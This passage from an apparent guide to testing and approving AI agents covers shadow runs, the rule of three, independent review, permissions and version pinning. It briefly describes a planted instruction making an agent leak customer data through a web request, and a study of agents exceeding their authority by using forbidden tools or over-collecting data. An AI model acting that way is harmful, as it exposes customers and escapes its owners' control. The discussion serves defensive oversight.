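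Some disagreement is unavoidable because the incumbent is inconsistent. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes an agent that decides which caregivers to contact about open shifts in home care. Its developers wanted to replace its large model with a smaller one. They recorded every live decision and used the records to train and test the replacement. They measured how often the large model agreed with itself as a baseline, and added a blinded human evaluation. The shop could set a similar baseline by giving the same 200 requests to two clerks. If the clerks disagree with each other on 6% of them, a 6% disagreement with the agent is not unusual.

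Reviewed disagreements are also useful for later tests. In the customer-service system described in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), records of live conversations go into review queues and replay sets but never change the agent's rules directly. This prevents a mistaken correction from changing the live agent before anyone has checked it.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the refund agent completes a shadow run without a single serious error, such as proposing a $200 refund for a parcel that is still in transit. The shop wants to know how high the agent's true rate of serious errors could be. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

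(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, the same limit as for sandbox tests. Doctors have long used this "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

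With 2,000 requests a day, the rule gives the following results:

| Runs without a serious error | Length of shadow run | Upper bound on error rate | Errors this still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.5 days | 0.1% | 2 a day |
| 30,000 | 15 days | 0.01% | 1 every 5 days |
| 300,000 | 150 days | 0.001% | 1 every 50 days |

The 0.1% bound is an upper limit. The agent may make no serious errors, but 3,000 clean runs are too few to rule out two a day.

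If the agent makes one serious error, the upper bound becomes about 4.7/n, and the shop needs roughly 474,000 runs, or 237 days, to reach 1 in 100,000. If the builders fix the fault instead of continuing the count, they create a new release candidate and the count restarts from zero. Few businesses will wait that long, so where very rare errors would be intolerable, the shop needs limits that work regardless of the agent's judgement, such as the payment service's $200 limit.

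Agent researchers have also seen misleading counts of zero failures. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment that set tools to fail at chosen rates. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, no failures occurred in any of 90 groups of 50 trials. The formula predicts almost exactly this result, since even at 1 in 1,000, a group of 50 has a 95% chance of no failures.

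A 95% bound is sometimes wrong. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent* (2026) reports a random scheduler that had a 1-in-70 chance of succeeding at one kind of task but failed in all 256 runs. The rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.2%, below the true rate of 1.4%. The chance of 256 straight failures was only 2.5%, but a company that tests dozens of agents should expect to be misled like this occasionally.

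### The assumptions behind the 3/n rule

The calculation requires independent runs. If a courier's tracking system goes down, hundreds of requests may contain the same wrong delivery date, and the agent will probably treat them all alike. If requests arrived in groups of ten that the agent always handled identically, 3,000 requests would provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the upper bound would be 1%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) lists shared hidden causes among the conditions that can make its method for bounding an agent's risk fail.

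Replaying the same requests many times does not help much. A hundred replays of 3,000 requests make 300,000 runs, which show how consistently the agent handles those requests but include no new kinds of customer.

The runs must also resemble future work. A shadow run in March includes no Christmas returns, and a recording goes out of date as products and customers change. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) notes that no recording of traffic fully matches what arrives in production.

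Finally, the upper bound holds only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only half, the bound doubles, so 3,000 apparently clean runs are consistent with up to four serious errors a day. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked when a study reports no harmful events. The same question applies to an agent, particularly if reviewers examined only its disagreements with the clerks.

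Even very large replays miss the rarest failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Teams therefore still need sandbox tests that deliberately provoke failures.

### Where shadow runs break down

After the first blocked write, the agent continues from an invented result. The refund agent might check the order after "paying", find no refund, and try again. In production it would have found the refund, so the second attempt is an artefact of the test. The engineers can reduce the problem by storing the blocked writes and adding them to what the agent reads later, but they then have to imitate every consequence of a write, including the bank declining a payment.

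This is a modest problem for the refund agent, because it pays near the end of its work. It is much worse for a coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls. If each simulated result had a 99% chance of being accurate, a task with 100 such results would have only about a 37% chance that all of them were accurate.

People do not react to actions that never happen. If the agent asks for a photo of the broken lamp but the clerk simply pays, the customer never sends the photo, and the shop can't learn what the agent would have done with it. Because the rest of the conversation follows the clerk's decision, the shop can score only the agent's next step and then return the agent to the real conversation, much as Williams and colleagues regenerate a single reply. In their preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but that may not hold for an agent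 whose actions change what customers do. Fraudsters do not react either, since they can't discover that the agent accepts a certain excuse.

Simulated customers can fill part of this gap. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests agents that help customers with their cards. A language model plays the customer and replies to the agent, while simulated tools answer the agent's calls. The researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four past versions of an agent, and the automatic scores from the simulated and real conversations were highly correlated across versions. Four versions are few for judging a correlation, but a later live comparison provided better evidence. In it, an agent developed with the simulator raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by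 4.9 percentage points. The method does not test the bank's own systems, because the simulated tools never contact them.

Some reads have side effects. Opening a message may mark it as read, and the clerk may then overlook it. A link that works only once may expire when the agent follows it, and heavy use of the delivery lookup may exhaust the shop's daily quota. Reads can also leak data. If a planted instruction tells the agent to fetch a web page whose address contains the customer's details, the owner of that page receives them. The software should therefore allow a short list of approved reads and block everything else.

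Customers' private data may end up in the agent's logs, on reviewers' screens and on an outside developer's servers. Protecting that data can make the test less representative. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who had allowed their data to be used to improve the models. They left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Their main results therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic, and problems with attachments could not appear in them.

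During a shadow run, the shop pays for both the clerks and the agent to do the same work. If the model costs $0.10 per request, 300,000 requests cost $30,000. Review may cost more than that. A 6% disagreement rate would produce 18,000 disagreements, which would take 900 hours to review at three minutes each. The shop can save time by reviewing every large or forbidden payment and only a random sample of the rest, but it may then miss some errors.

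### Published shadow runs

Companies publish very few measurements of shadow runs with AI agents. Two reports from 2026 give useful numbers, but both are about software that checks an agent's work. Neither shows how an agent performed a whole job alongside the people who do it now.

*Owner-Harm* (2026) describes Nous, a system that checks agents' actions and blocks those that could harm the agent's owner. Nous ran in shadow beside an older set of fixed rules for at least 11 days and 30,204 calls. The two systems gave the same result on 99.47% of calls. Nous flagged 157 actions that the old rules had allowed, mostly cases in which an agent read data and then sent it to an untrusted destination. It also flagged four legitimate actions. The team then made Nous the main system for blocking actions and saw no regressions afterwards.

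The 157 extra catches are a good example of disagreement in the candidate's favour, but the evidence for them is limited because the system's developer checked only a sample and knew what Nous had decided in each case. The high agreement rate is also weak evidence of safety, since a harmful action that both systems allowed would count as agreement.

The other report, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), describes a checker for plausible-looking but faulty agent output. On its first day in shadow, the checker raised a false alarm about star ratings, which are repetitive for a legitimate reason. About ten content sources used the same rating field, so the false alarm would have recurred daily. The developers corrected the rule the same day, reran their offline tests, and then recorded 26 days without an alarm.

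This is a convincing case for a shadow run, because it exposed a recurring fault before the checker could block anything. The 26 quiet days are weaker evidence, because by the exact version of the 3/n calculation, false alarms could still be occurring on up to about 11% of days. Those days also don't show that the checker catches bad output in production, since it caught none during that time.

Other publications recommend shadow runs without reporting one. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) proposes a pilot of two to four weeks beside human operators, but its own results come from a single simulated incident. Companies may well run such pilots without publishing the results. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed teams for 20 case studies and surveyed 86 practitioners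 with deployed systems. They found that 74% of production agents depended mainly on human evaluation. A company planning a shadow run therefore has little outside data on the disagreement rate to expect, and will first have to measure a baseline from its own clerks' work.

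## How an independent review is carried out

The independent review follows the shadow run, when the shop has a long record of the agent's proposals and its builders want to go live. The order of the review's steps matters. The reviewer may approve a version that customers never use if the builders can still edit the agent. A reviewer who picks the pass mark after seeing the scores can also set it low enough for almost any score to pass.

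### From frozen candidate to decision

The builders begin by freezing the candidate. They describe every part of it in one file, identifying the model by its dated name, and compute a cryptographic hash of the file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one comma produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash, so anyone can recompute it later to check whether the file has changed. The shop's model runs on an outside developer's servers, so the hash covers only the model's name, and the shop has to trust the developer not to change the dated version.

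The builders and the reviewer then write down the promotion rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this before the first comparison, and running the current system through the same cases to get a baseline. A team that finds its rule too strict can still change it, but must do so openly, in a new version.

The shop should work out how many daily errors a borrowed threshold would allow before adopting it, as with the 0.1% rule of thumb. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) requires, among other things, a correctness score of at least 0.90 and a harm rate below 5%. If those rates carried over to refunds, the shop could make 200 wrong decisions a day, nearly 100 of them harmful. The scheme also requires a person to sign off before release, and for refunds that person should refuse, because these error counts are reason enough.

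Next, the builders hand over their evidence and the reviewer reruns some of the sandbox tests, perhaps 50, including every test that ends in a payment. If a result doesn't repeat, the agent may be inconsistent, or the builders may have tested something other than the frozen candidate. The reviewer should work from logs and database records, not from the builders' summary. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design company MewDesign uses AI agents to plan, write, review and release code. It warns of "correlated review", in which a reviewer who shares the builder's assumptions and context may just restate the builder's conclusion.

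The reviewer also adds tests that the builders have never seen. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes reserving a set of audit cases that nobody uses until the candidate is frozen. If the builders learn the results and change the agent, the new candidate needs new cases, because the old ones are no longer unseen. The shop can easily get new cases from the requests that arrived after the freeze, which already include the clerks' decisions.

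Software usually scores most of these tests, so the reviewer has to check the scoring too. Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates each, with no real agents. The harmful candidates were 0.10 worse than the incumbent on a scale from 0 to 1, and a candidate had to score at least 0.05 better than the incumbent to pass. When the automatic scorer overrated candidates by 0.25, the harmful ones appeared 0.15 better, and at least one passed in 2,997 of the campaigns. No harmful candidate passed in any campaign when the rule allowed for the scorer's error, estimated from a separate sample.

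Even with 5,000 audit cases and another 5,000 for checking the scorer on each measure, the corrected rule accepted only about two-thirds of the good candidates. Checking 5,000 refunds by hand at three minutes each would take 250 hours. Most reviewers will have to use a smaller sample and accept a weaker guarantee, but even a few hundred hand-checked scores would reveal a scorer that overrates candidates as much as the one in the simulation did.

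The reviewer then approves the candidate, approves it with limits, or refuses it. Lonkar separates refusals based on evidence that the candidate is worse from those based on inconclusive evidence. The incumbent stays in use either way, but the builders need to know whether they have a fault to fix or may only need more test data.

### What goes in the file

Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, a framework for assessing companies' agents, lists twelve documents, including a table of who may approve what and a register of each tool's limits. Sure would ask for less evidence from an agent that summarises public help pages than from one that can start refunds. A small shop could manage with eight items:

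| Item | What the refund agent's file contains | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide refund requests of up to $200; pass bank disputes to a clerk | Tries requests just outside the purpose |
| Permissions | Read order and delivery records; refund the original card | Compares the list with the live settings |
| Test results | Repeated runs, planted instructions and tool outages | Reruns a sample |
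| Shadow results | Disagreements with the clerks, who was wrong, and the cost | Rechecks a random sample, including agreements |
| Known failures | For example, orders that arrive in two parcels | Confirms that these cases go to a clerk |
| Rollback test | Date of the last rehearsal and the minutes it took | Watches or repeats the rehearsal |
| Monitoring plan | The numbers someone watches, and the values that stop the agent | Asks who is watching on a Sunday |
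| Owner | A name and a deputy | Checks that both can stop the agent |

The agent's builders have the most reason to keep the list of known failures short. The reviewer should be suspicious of an empty list after 30,000 shadow requests, since the agent will have failed some of them.

The team should rehearse the rollback described in the file. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells teams to trigger a rollback deliberately before they depend on one, in *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*. Lonkar lists what a team may need to recover, including the previous configuration, the tool versions, the routing settings and a way to restore any memory the candidate changed. These steps don't recover money the agent has already paid out, so the file should also describe how the shop would find and correct wrong refunds.

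A long review file can still lack essential evidence. In the system that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built to authorise agents' actions, each rule specifies the types of evidence it requires, so ten weak documents cannot replace one missing change approval. The same principle suits a review file, where a hundred pages of sandbox results cannot replace the rollback test. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) applies a similar idea to scores. A serious failure caps the score used for the release decision, while a second, uncapped score shows the builders whether successive versions are improving.

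### Checking permissions separately

The file lists the permissions the agent should have. The agent's actual permissions are usually set in another system, often by engineers after the approval meeting. For example, Microsoft's older procedure for publishing agents gives the agent a new identity without the permissions it had in development. If nobody grants them again, tools that worked in every test fail on release day. An engineer then has to fix a live service in a hurry, and the quickest fix is to grant broad access.

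Microsoft's instructions for configuring agents describe a newer procedure, in which the agent keeps one identity through all its versions. This avoids the failed tools, but access granted for version 7 remains in place for version 8. Because the access belongs to the identity, an administrator can also widen it without creating a new version for anyone to review.

The agent's data can change in the same way. In *Promote a Copilot Agent Across Environments with WIQD*, Levert (2026) connects a single package for a personnel-policy agent to a test library in development and to an approved, read-only library in the pilot. A reviewer who inspected only the package would not know which documents the agent could read.

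Extra access is dangerous even if no attacker finds it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 25,207 runs by 13 models for cases where an agent exceeded its authority simply because more access looked useful. The researchers looked for agents that read data without permission, used forbidden tools, widened the task, or continued after they should have stopped. The most common problem was collecting too much data early in the task.

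The reviewer should export the live permissions on release day and compare them with the file, line by line. Because two permissions can combine in ways nobody intended, the reviewer should also use the agent's own credentials and test data to try to issue a $201 refund, send a refund to a different card and open a staff record. All three attempts should fail.

Permissions also grow after release. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends an immediate alert whenever someone changes an agent's permissions, and regular human reviews, with more frequent ones for riskier agents. Another approach is to release the permissions together with the code. Akuity's *How to Deliver AI Agents with NVIDIA OpenShell and Kargo* demonstrates this with software that checks the access rules before each deployment, but the demonstration is a proof of concept, and Akuity sells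 deployment tools.

### Releasing the version that was reviewed

A review applies to one version of an agent, but ordinary deployment software can easily release another. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026), a post from October, explains that Microsoft Foundry, a service for building and running agents, by default sends users to an agent's newest version, which may not be the one reviewed.

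If version 7 of the refund agent is serving customers and the builders create version 8 to test it, the default setting makes version 8 start serving customers at once, before anyone has tested it. Microsoft advises pinning the live service to version 7 before creating version 8. Its technical reference also describes a "draft" label, which keeps a candidate from counting as the latest version.

The second trap, after the tests, is releasing a version nobody reviewed. For example, while the reviewer is examining version 8, a colleague might correct a sentence in the instructions, which Foundry records as version 9. If the release script fetches the latest version, customers get version 9. Microsoft therefore tells teams to record the candidate's exact version number once and never look up "latest" again.

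Lonkar's framework also requires that the candidate not change itself while the shop monitors it after release. If an agent rewrites its own instructions during a limited live release, each new version needs its own review, unless the shop has a separately justified method for letting the agent learn during live use.

A deployment can also succeed with the wrong code. *The deployment succeeded, but I deployed the wrong agent* (El Bruno, 2026) describes three sample agents that ran without errors but gave the wrong answer to "Who are you?" El Bruno had deployed them between 11:30 and 11:54, but the new instructions didn't reach the working folder until 12:04. To catch this mistake, a script compares the code's identifier with the approved one before deployment, and afterwards someone asks the live agent a question that only the intended version will answer correctly.

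At MewDesign, code once changed after someone had approved it. Pang and colleagues now tie each approval to a named approver, one action, one environment and one exact version of the code. Each approval works only once, and approval for the test environment does not cover production. In one recorded case, a new change arrived after approval, so the workflow discarded the approval and did not reuse the old test results. A small gap remains because a change could still arrive between the last check and the release.

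Other designs enforce the link with signatures. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), the test system, the code review and the security scan each sign a statement for one deployment request. The statements expire, so nobody can reuse an old test result. In *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026), a benchmark pass does not count as permission to serve users.

### Matching the approvals to the risk

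Few organisations could give every change the full review. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes into three tiers (SME stands for subject-matter expert):

| Tier | AWS's examples | An example for the refund agent | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Minor wording changes; logging settings | A new closing line in emails | Automated checks only |
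| 2, medium risk | New tool connections; restructured prompts; model parameters | Delivery lookups for a second courier | Automated checks and peer review |
| 3, high risk | More autonomy; new kinds of tool; a new model; changed guardrails | Raising the limit from $200 to $500 | Automated checks and several approvers, including the technical lead and the business owner |

The scheme fits the rule that any edit creates a new candidate. The new closing line still goes through the automated tests under a new version number, but it does not require a meeting.

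Sorting changes into tiers is harder than the table suggests. AWS reserves Tier 1 for edits that cannot materially alter the agent's behaviour, but even a one-word edit, such as changing "may refund" to "should refund", could do that. Builders who want a quick release also have a reason to call a change minor. If a Tier 1 change moves the refund rate in automated tests by more than the usual variation between runs, the shop should treat it as Tier 2 or 3. Lonkar advises setting the tier before anyone sees the test results. Moving a change to a higher tier afterwards is consistent with the purpose of that advice, but moving it to a lower one is not.

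Tier 3 also lacks an independent reviewer. The technical lead may have built the agent, and the business owner may be waiting for the savings, so both can have a stake in the release. A shop that adopts the tiers should add a reviewer who has no such stake. When an approver fails to respond, AWS advises approving low-risk changes automatically and passing others to a backup approver. The shop should be careful with this advice and never treat silence as approval for anything that can move money.

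### A sample decision

Suppose the builders have completed a 15-day shadow run of 30,000 requests and found no serious errors. The reviewer's decision might read:

> Refund agent version 8 (hash beginning 4f9c21) is approved with limits for 14 days. The request was to move it from the shadow run to a limited live release of 100 requests a day, with refunds of up to $200. Two pieces of evidence are missing. The builders tested a lost payment confirmation only against the simulated payment service, so no test shows that the real service refuses a second refund. People checked the 1,800 requests on which the agent and the clerks disagreed, but none of the 28,200 on which they agreed. During the release, the agent may receive at most 100 requests a day, each for $50 or less. The payment service must stop the agent's payments at $5,000 a day, and must pass a test of that stop before the release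 begins. The limit rises to $200 per request if a working copy of the payment service refuses the second refund in all 20 attempts and 300 randomly chosen agreements contain no serious error. The approval ends at once if the agent pays for an order twice, if its permissions differ from the file, or if anyone changes the agent.

The first gap is realistic. In a November post on improving live agents, Microsoft (2026) lists unsafe retries among the failures often found in a refund agent's records. This gap is also the reason for the daily stop, because a hundred requests of $50 add up to $5,000 only if the agent pays each one once, and nobody has yet shown that it will.

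The reviewer restricts which requests the agent receives and leaves its payment ceiling at $200. Under a lower ceiling, the service could keep refusing the agent's payments, and the tests never covered that situation. Lifting the restriction later does not create a new candidate, because the agent had the $200 ceiling in every test.

Checking 300 agreements takes about 15 hours. If none contains a serious error, then by the rule of three at most 1% of such requests would have one, or roughly one a day in a release of this size. That rate is tolerable at 100 requests a day but would not be at 2,000, so the next promotion will need more evidence.

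The last paragraph of the decision makes it useful to the builders, who would learn little from "not enough testing". Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built a system that automatically produces a similar record for single actions, showing which evidence supported the decision, what was missing and which changes would reverse it. In Sure's invented example, company policy requires extra approval for payments above $50,000, so the agent may prepare a $75,000 payment to a supplier but not send it. Once a finance approver signs, the same request goes through, and the record links the refusal to the later approval.

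### When review becomes a queue

Careful reviews take hours, and agents are numerous and change often. According to Microsoft (2026), organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its software for overseeing agents, in the six months after the software's launch in May. Akuity cites a 2025 survey by the investment firm Amplify Partners in which 70% of respondents updated their prompts at least monthly.

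Suppose a company has 200 agents and changes each of them once a month. At six hours per review, that is 1,200 hours of work a month, enough for eight full-time reviewers. If the company has two, they can review 50 changes properly and leave 150 waiting, which the builders complain about, or they can spend about 90 minutes on each of the 200. Nobody can rerun tests, write new ones and check permissions in 90 minutes, so those reviews become a formality.

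People may also stop asking for review. AWS warns that requiring a person's approval for every change encourages staff to go around the process. Data from ordinary software development suggests that unreviewed work is becoming more common. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites figures from the vendor Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers, in which the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. The figures do not show why, or whether those changes failed more often.

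The best remedy is to let software reject bad candidates first. Under AWS's scheme, a change that fails the automated checks never reaches a person. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a rule that combines three sets of tests. The release is blocked if the pass rate in any set is below 60%, it proceeds if all three sets pass completely, and people examine the cases in between. For an agent that pays refunds, people should also examine the complete passes, but they still wouldn't need to examine the clear failures. AWS suggests starting with thresholds near the agent's current performance and tightening them as its record improves, because overly strict thresholds delay harmless changes.

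Sorting by risk saves even more time. If 140 of the company's 200 monthly changes are Tier 1, 50 are Tier 2 and 10 are Tier 3, the independent reviewers have 60 hours of work instead of 1,200. Peer reviews of an hour each add 50 hours, spread over the building teams. The two reviewers then have time to check a random sample of Tier 1 changes to see whether the builders classified them honestly. This mix is invented, and a company that changes models every month would save much less.

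The company should also measure the reviewers' work, for example by tracking the hours spent on each review, the number of open requests, the longest wait, and the shares of candidates that reviewers refuse or approve with limits. If the hours per review fall by half while the files stay the same length, the reviewers are probably skipping steps. In a small example from Pang and colleagues, three of the five code changes that reached the approval point for a test release went ahead and two stopped.

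A refusal rate is hard to interpret alone. A reviewer who has approved 40 candidates in a row may work with excellent builders or may have stopped reading the submissions. Setting a target for refusals would only lead reviewers to refuse candidates without good reason. The company can learn more by comparing approvals with later rollbacks, and by occasionally submitting a candidate with a planted fault, such as a permission that is missing from the file. If the reviewer approves it, the company has found a weakness in its review without any customer losing money.

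## Why builders and reviewers are kept apart, and what the evidence shows

Organisations have someone other than the builders review the refund agent, even though the builders know it best and could rerun the tests and write the decision faster. They do this because builders have blind spots, want the release to go ahead, and occasionally have something to hide. Separation helps with each problem for a different reason, so a reviewer who deals well with one may be useless against another.

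Blind spots arise when people test a design with the same assumptions they used to make it. Suppose the builders believe that every order arrives in one parcel. They write both the agent's instructions and its tests on that assumption, and the agent passes every test. More care would not help, because the builders don't know there is anything to look for. They need a reviewer with different knowledge, such as a clerk who deals with split deliveries every week. A reviewer from another department may have the same blind spot if they learned about the agent from the builders' presentation.

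Wanting to release an agent affects how people treat doubtful results. A builder who has promised the agent by Christmas can distort the evidence without lying, by rerunning only the tests that failed. If the agent passes a test 90% of the time, a second try after each failure raises the recorded pass rate to 99% (1 − 0.1²). A reviewer who gains nothing from the launch has less reason to rerun only the failures. The LessWrong post *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity* extends the argument to pay, since an evaluator who owns shares may lose money when a bad finding delays a product.

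Misconduct is harder to find by testing. A dishonest builder could add a line to the instructions that approves every claim from a friend's address. The builder's tests will never use that address, and a reviewer who samples 200 requests probably won't see it either. Dividing powers protects against this, as with a cheque that needs two signatures. A builder who cannot release the agent alone or edit it after the review has to find an accomplice or get the line past a reviewer who reads the full instructions. That reviewer can be effective even with the same training and assumptions as the builder.

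### Degrees of independence

A reviewer can be more or less separate from the builders. In order of increasing independence, the refund shop's options are:

| Reviewer | What the shop gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague on the building team | Someone else looks for slips, and nobody releases alone | The colleague has the same assumptions, deadline and manager |
| A member of another team | The reviewer did not design the agent | Both teams may report to a director who wants the launch |
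| Someone in another reporting line, such as compliance | The reviewer's manager gains nothing from the launch | Everyone still works for the same company |
| An outside body | The reviewer's career does not depend on the shop | The shop may choose the reviewer, pay the fee and decide what to show |

The order reflects how much pressure each reviewer faces to approve, and reviewers under less pressure often know less about the work. An outside auditor who has never processed a refund could miss the problem with split parcels that a clerk would notice at once. The clerk has a different bias, because the agent may take over the clerk's job. For a high-risk promotion, it is sensible to have clerks suggest difficult cases and someone in compliance make the decision.

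A colleague on the building team is too close to the work to count as an independent reviewer, though their check is still useful for small changes. Someone from another team counts as independent only if the director cannot overrule their refusal.

### Effective challenge in bank regulation

Banks faced this problem long before AI agents, because they use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate possible losses. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them corrected. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

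A reviewer needs independence, skill and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives, however skilled. One who doesn't understand how the agent works will approve whatever the builders present. And if a skilled, independent reviewer has no influence, nobody will act on their reports, even though they are accurate.

The 2011 guidance called for validation, the bank's term for checking a model, to be done mainly by staff who neither developed nor used the model and had no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed it critically and ran more checks. The refund agent's review follows the same pattern.

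On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge, and those who provide it should have expertise, organisational standing and "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". It drops the statement that validators generally have no stake in the result, and makes the quality of validation depend on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), reads the revision as placing less emphasis on independence.

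The agencies are right that putting reviewers in a separate unit doesn't make a review good. But rigour is hard to observe from outside and often suffers when a launch is late, whereas a reporting line is easy to check. The revised text still lists misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a possible conflict of interest.

A footnote in the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but adds that a bank's wider risk management should guide its controls for such systems. The guidance is also unenforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The OCC's April notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies planned to ask for public information on banks' use of AI, including agents. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained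 that bankers would have to sort out the questions about agents themselves.

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that covers AI agents. It calls them "agentic SI" because it now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. It bases risk on what an agent can do rather than how advanced it is, so a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that drafts internal documents.

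The framework guides examiners and sets no requirements for banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adjust how independent its checks are based on the consequences of the use and how quickly the system changes. A bank with a refund agent could therefore design its review around all three parts of effective challenge, but neither 2026 document requires it to appoint an independent reviewer.

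### The chance that both checks miss a fault

The value of a second check depends on which faults it catches. A fault reaches customers if the builder misses it and the reviewer then misses it too:

P(both miss) = P(builder misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the builder missed)

If each of them misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, the result is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. But if the reviewer misses half of the faults that the builder missed, it is 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%, five times as many. Here is what happens to 1,000 faults in each case:

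| | Independent misses | Correlated misses |
|---|---|---|
| Builder misses | 100 | 100 |
| Reviewer misses among those 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Reviewer misses among the 900 the builder caught | 90 | 50 |
| Reviewer's total misses | 100 | 100 |
| Both miss | 10 | 50 |

The reviewer misses 10% of faults overall in both columns. If the shop tests its reviewer with ordinary planted faults, it will measure that 10% either way and may conclude that only 1% of faults get through. To measure how often the reviewer misses the faults that builders miss, the shop should plant faults that got past the builders before, such as those behind earlier incidents.

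The formula also shows that the most skilled reviewer isn't always the best choice. A less experienced reviewer who misses 30% of all faults, independently of the builder, leaves 3% undetected, while the more skilled reviewer, who tends to miss the same faults as the builder, leaves 5%.

### What happened when programmers worked separately

Software engineers once hoped that keeping people apart would be enough to make their work independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the teams make different mistakes, two versions will rarely be wrong at the same time.

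Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

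Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent. In the worst cases, eight programs failed on the same input.

The published counts also give a value for the second half of the formula. When one program failed on an input, a second program chosen at random also failed on it about 1.8% of the time. That is more than 25 times the average failure rate, so multiplying the two programs' failure rates would have greatly underestimated how often both fail. Correlation made the extra version much less valuable than the theory predicted, but it was still useful, because it was right on about 98% of the inputs where the first failed.

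Programmers who never spoke to each other could still write programs that failed on the same inputs, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, while others had made different errors that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. They thought that small changes, such as using a different programming language for each version, would do little to prevent these shared failures.

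To see how strong the effect can be, suppose 900 of 1,000 faults are easy and 100 are hard. The builder and the reviewer each miss one in 30 of the easy faults and 70% of the hard ones, and neither influences the other. Each misses 30 easy faults and 70 hard ones, or 10% of all faults. One easy fault (900 × 1/30 × 1/30) and 49 hard ones (100 × 0.7 × 0.7) get past both. That makes 50 faults, the same 5% as before, without any shared training or conversation.

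Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. Later researchers ran their own experiments, and Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. The amount of correlation surely varies with the problem and the people, but the 1986 result is enough to rule out assuming independence in a safety argument without evidence.

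Evidence that two checks fail independently is hard to collect when faults are rare. If each check misses one dangerous case in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same case one time in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming this directly would take about 300 million trials without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli made this objection about aircraft-grade software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Experiments cannot establish independence at the failure rates that matter for such software.

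Unlike someone writing a second program, an agent's reviewer sees the builders' work and may learn from it or adopt its assumptions. Still, the experiment suggests that the reviewer should spend extra time on the cases everyone finds difficult. For refunds, those might be split parcels, partial refunds and orders paid with two cards.

### Knight Capital's missing second check

A second check doesn't always need much independence. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a mistake that a colleague could probably have found in minutes. The SEC, the US securities regulator, described what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

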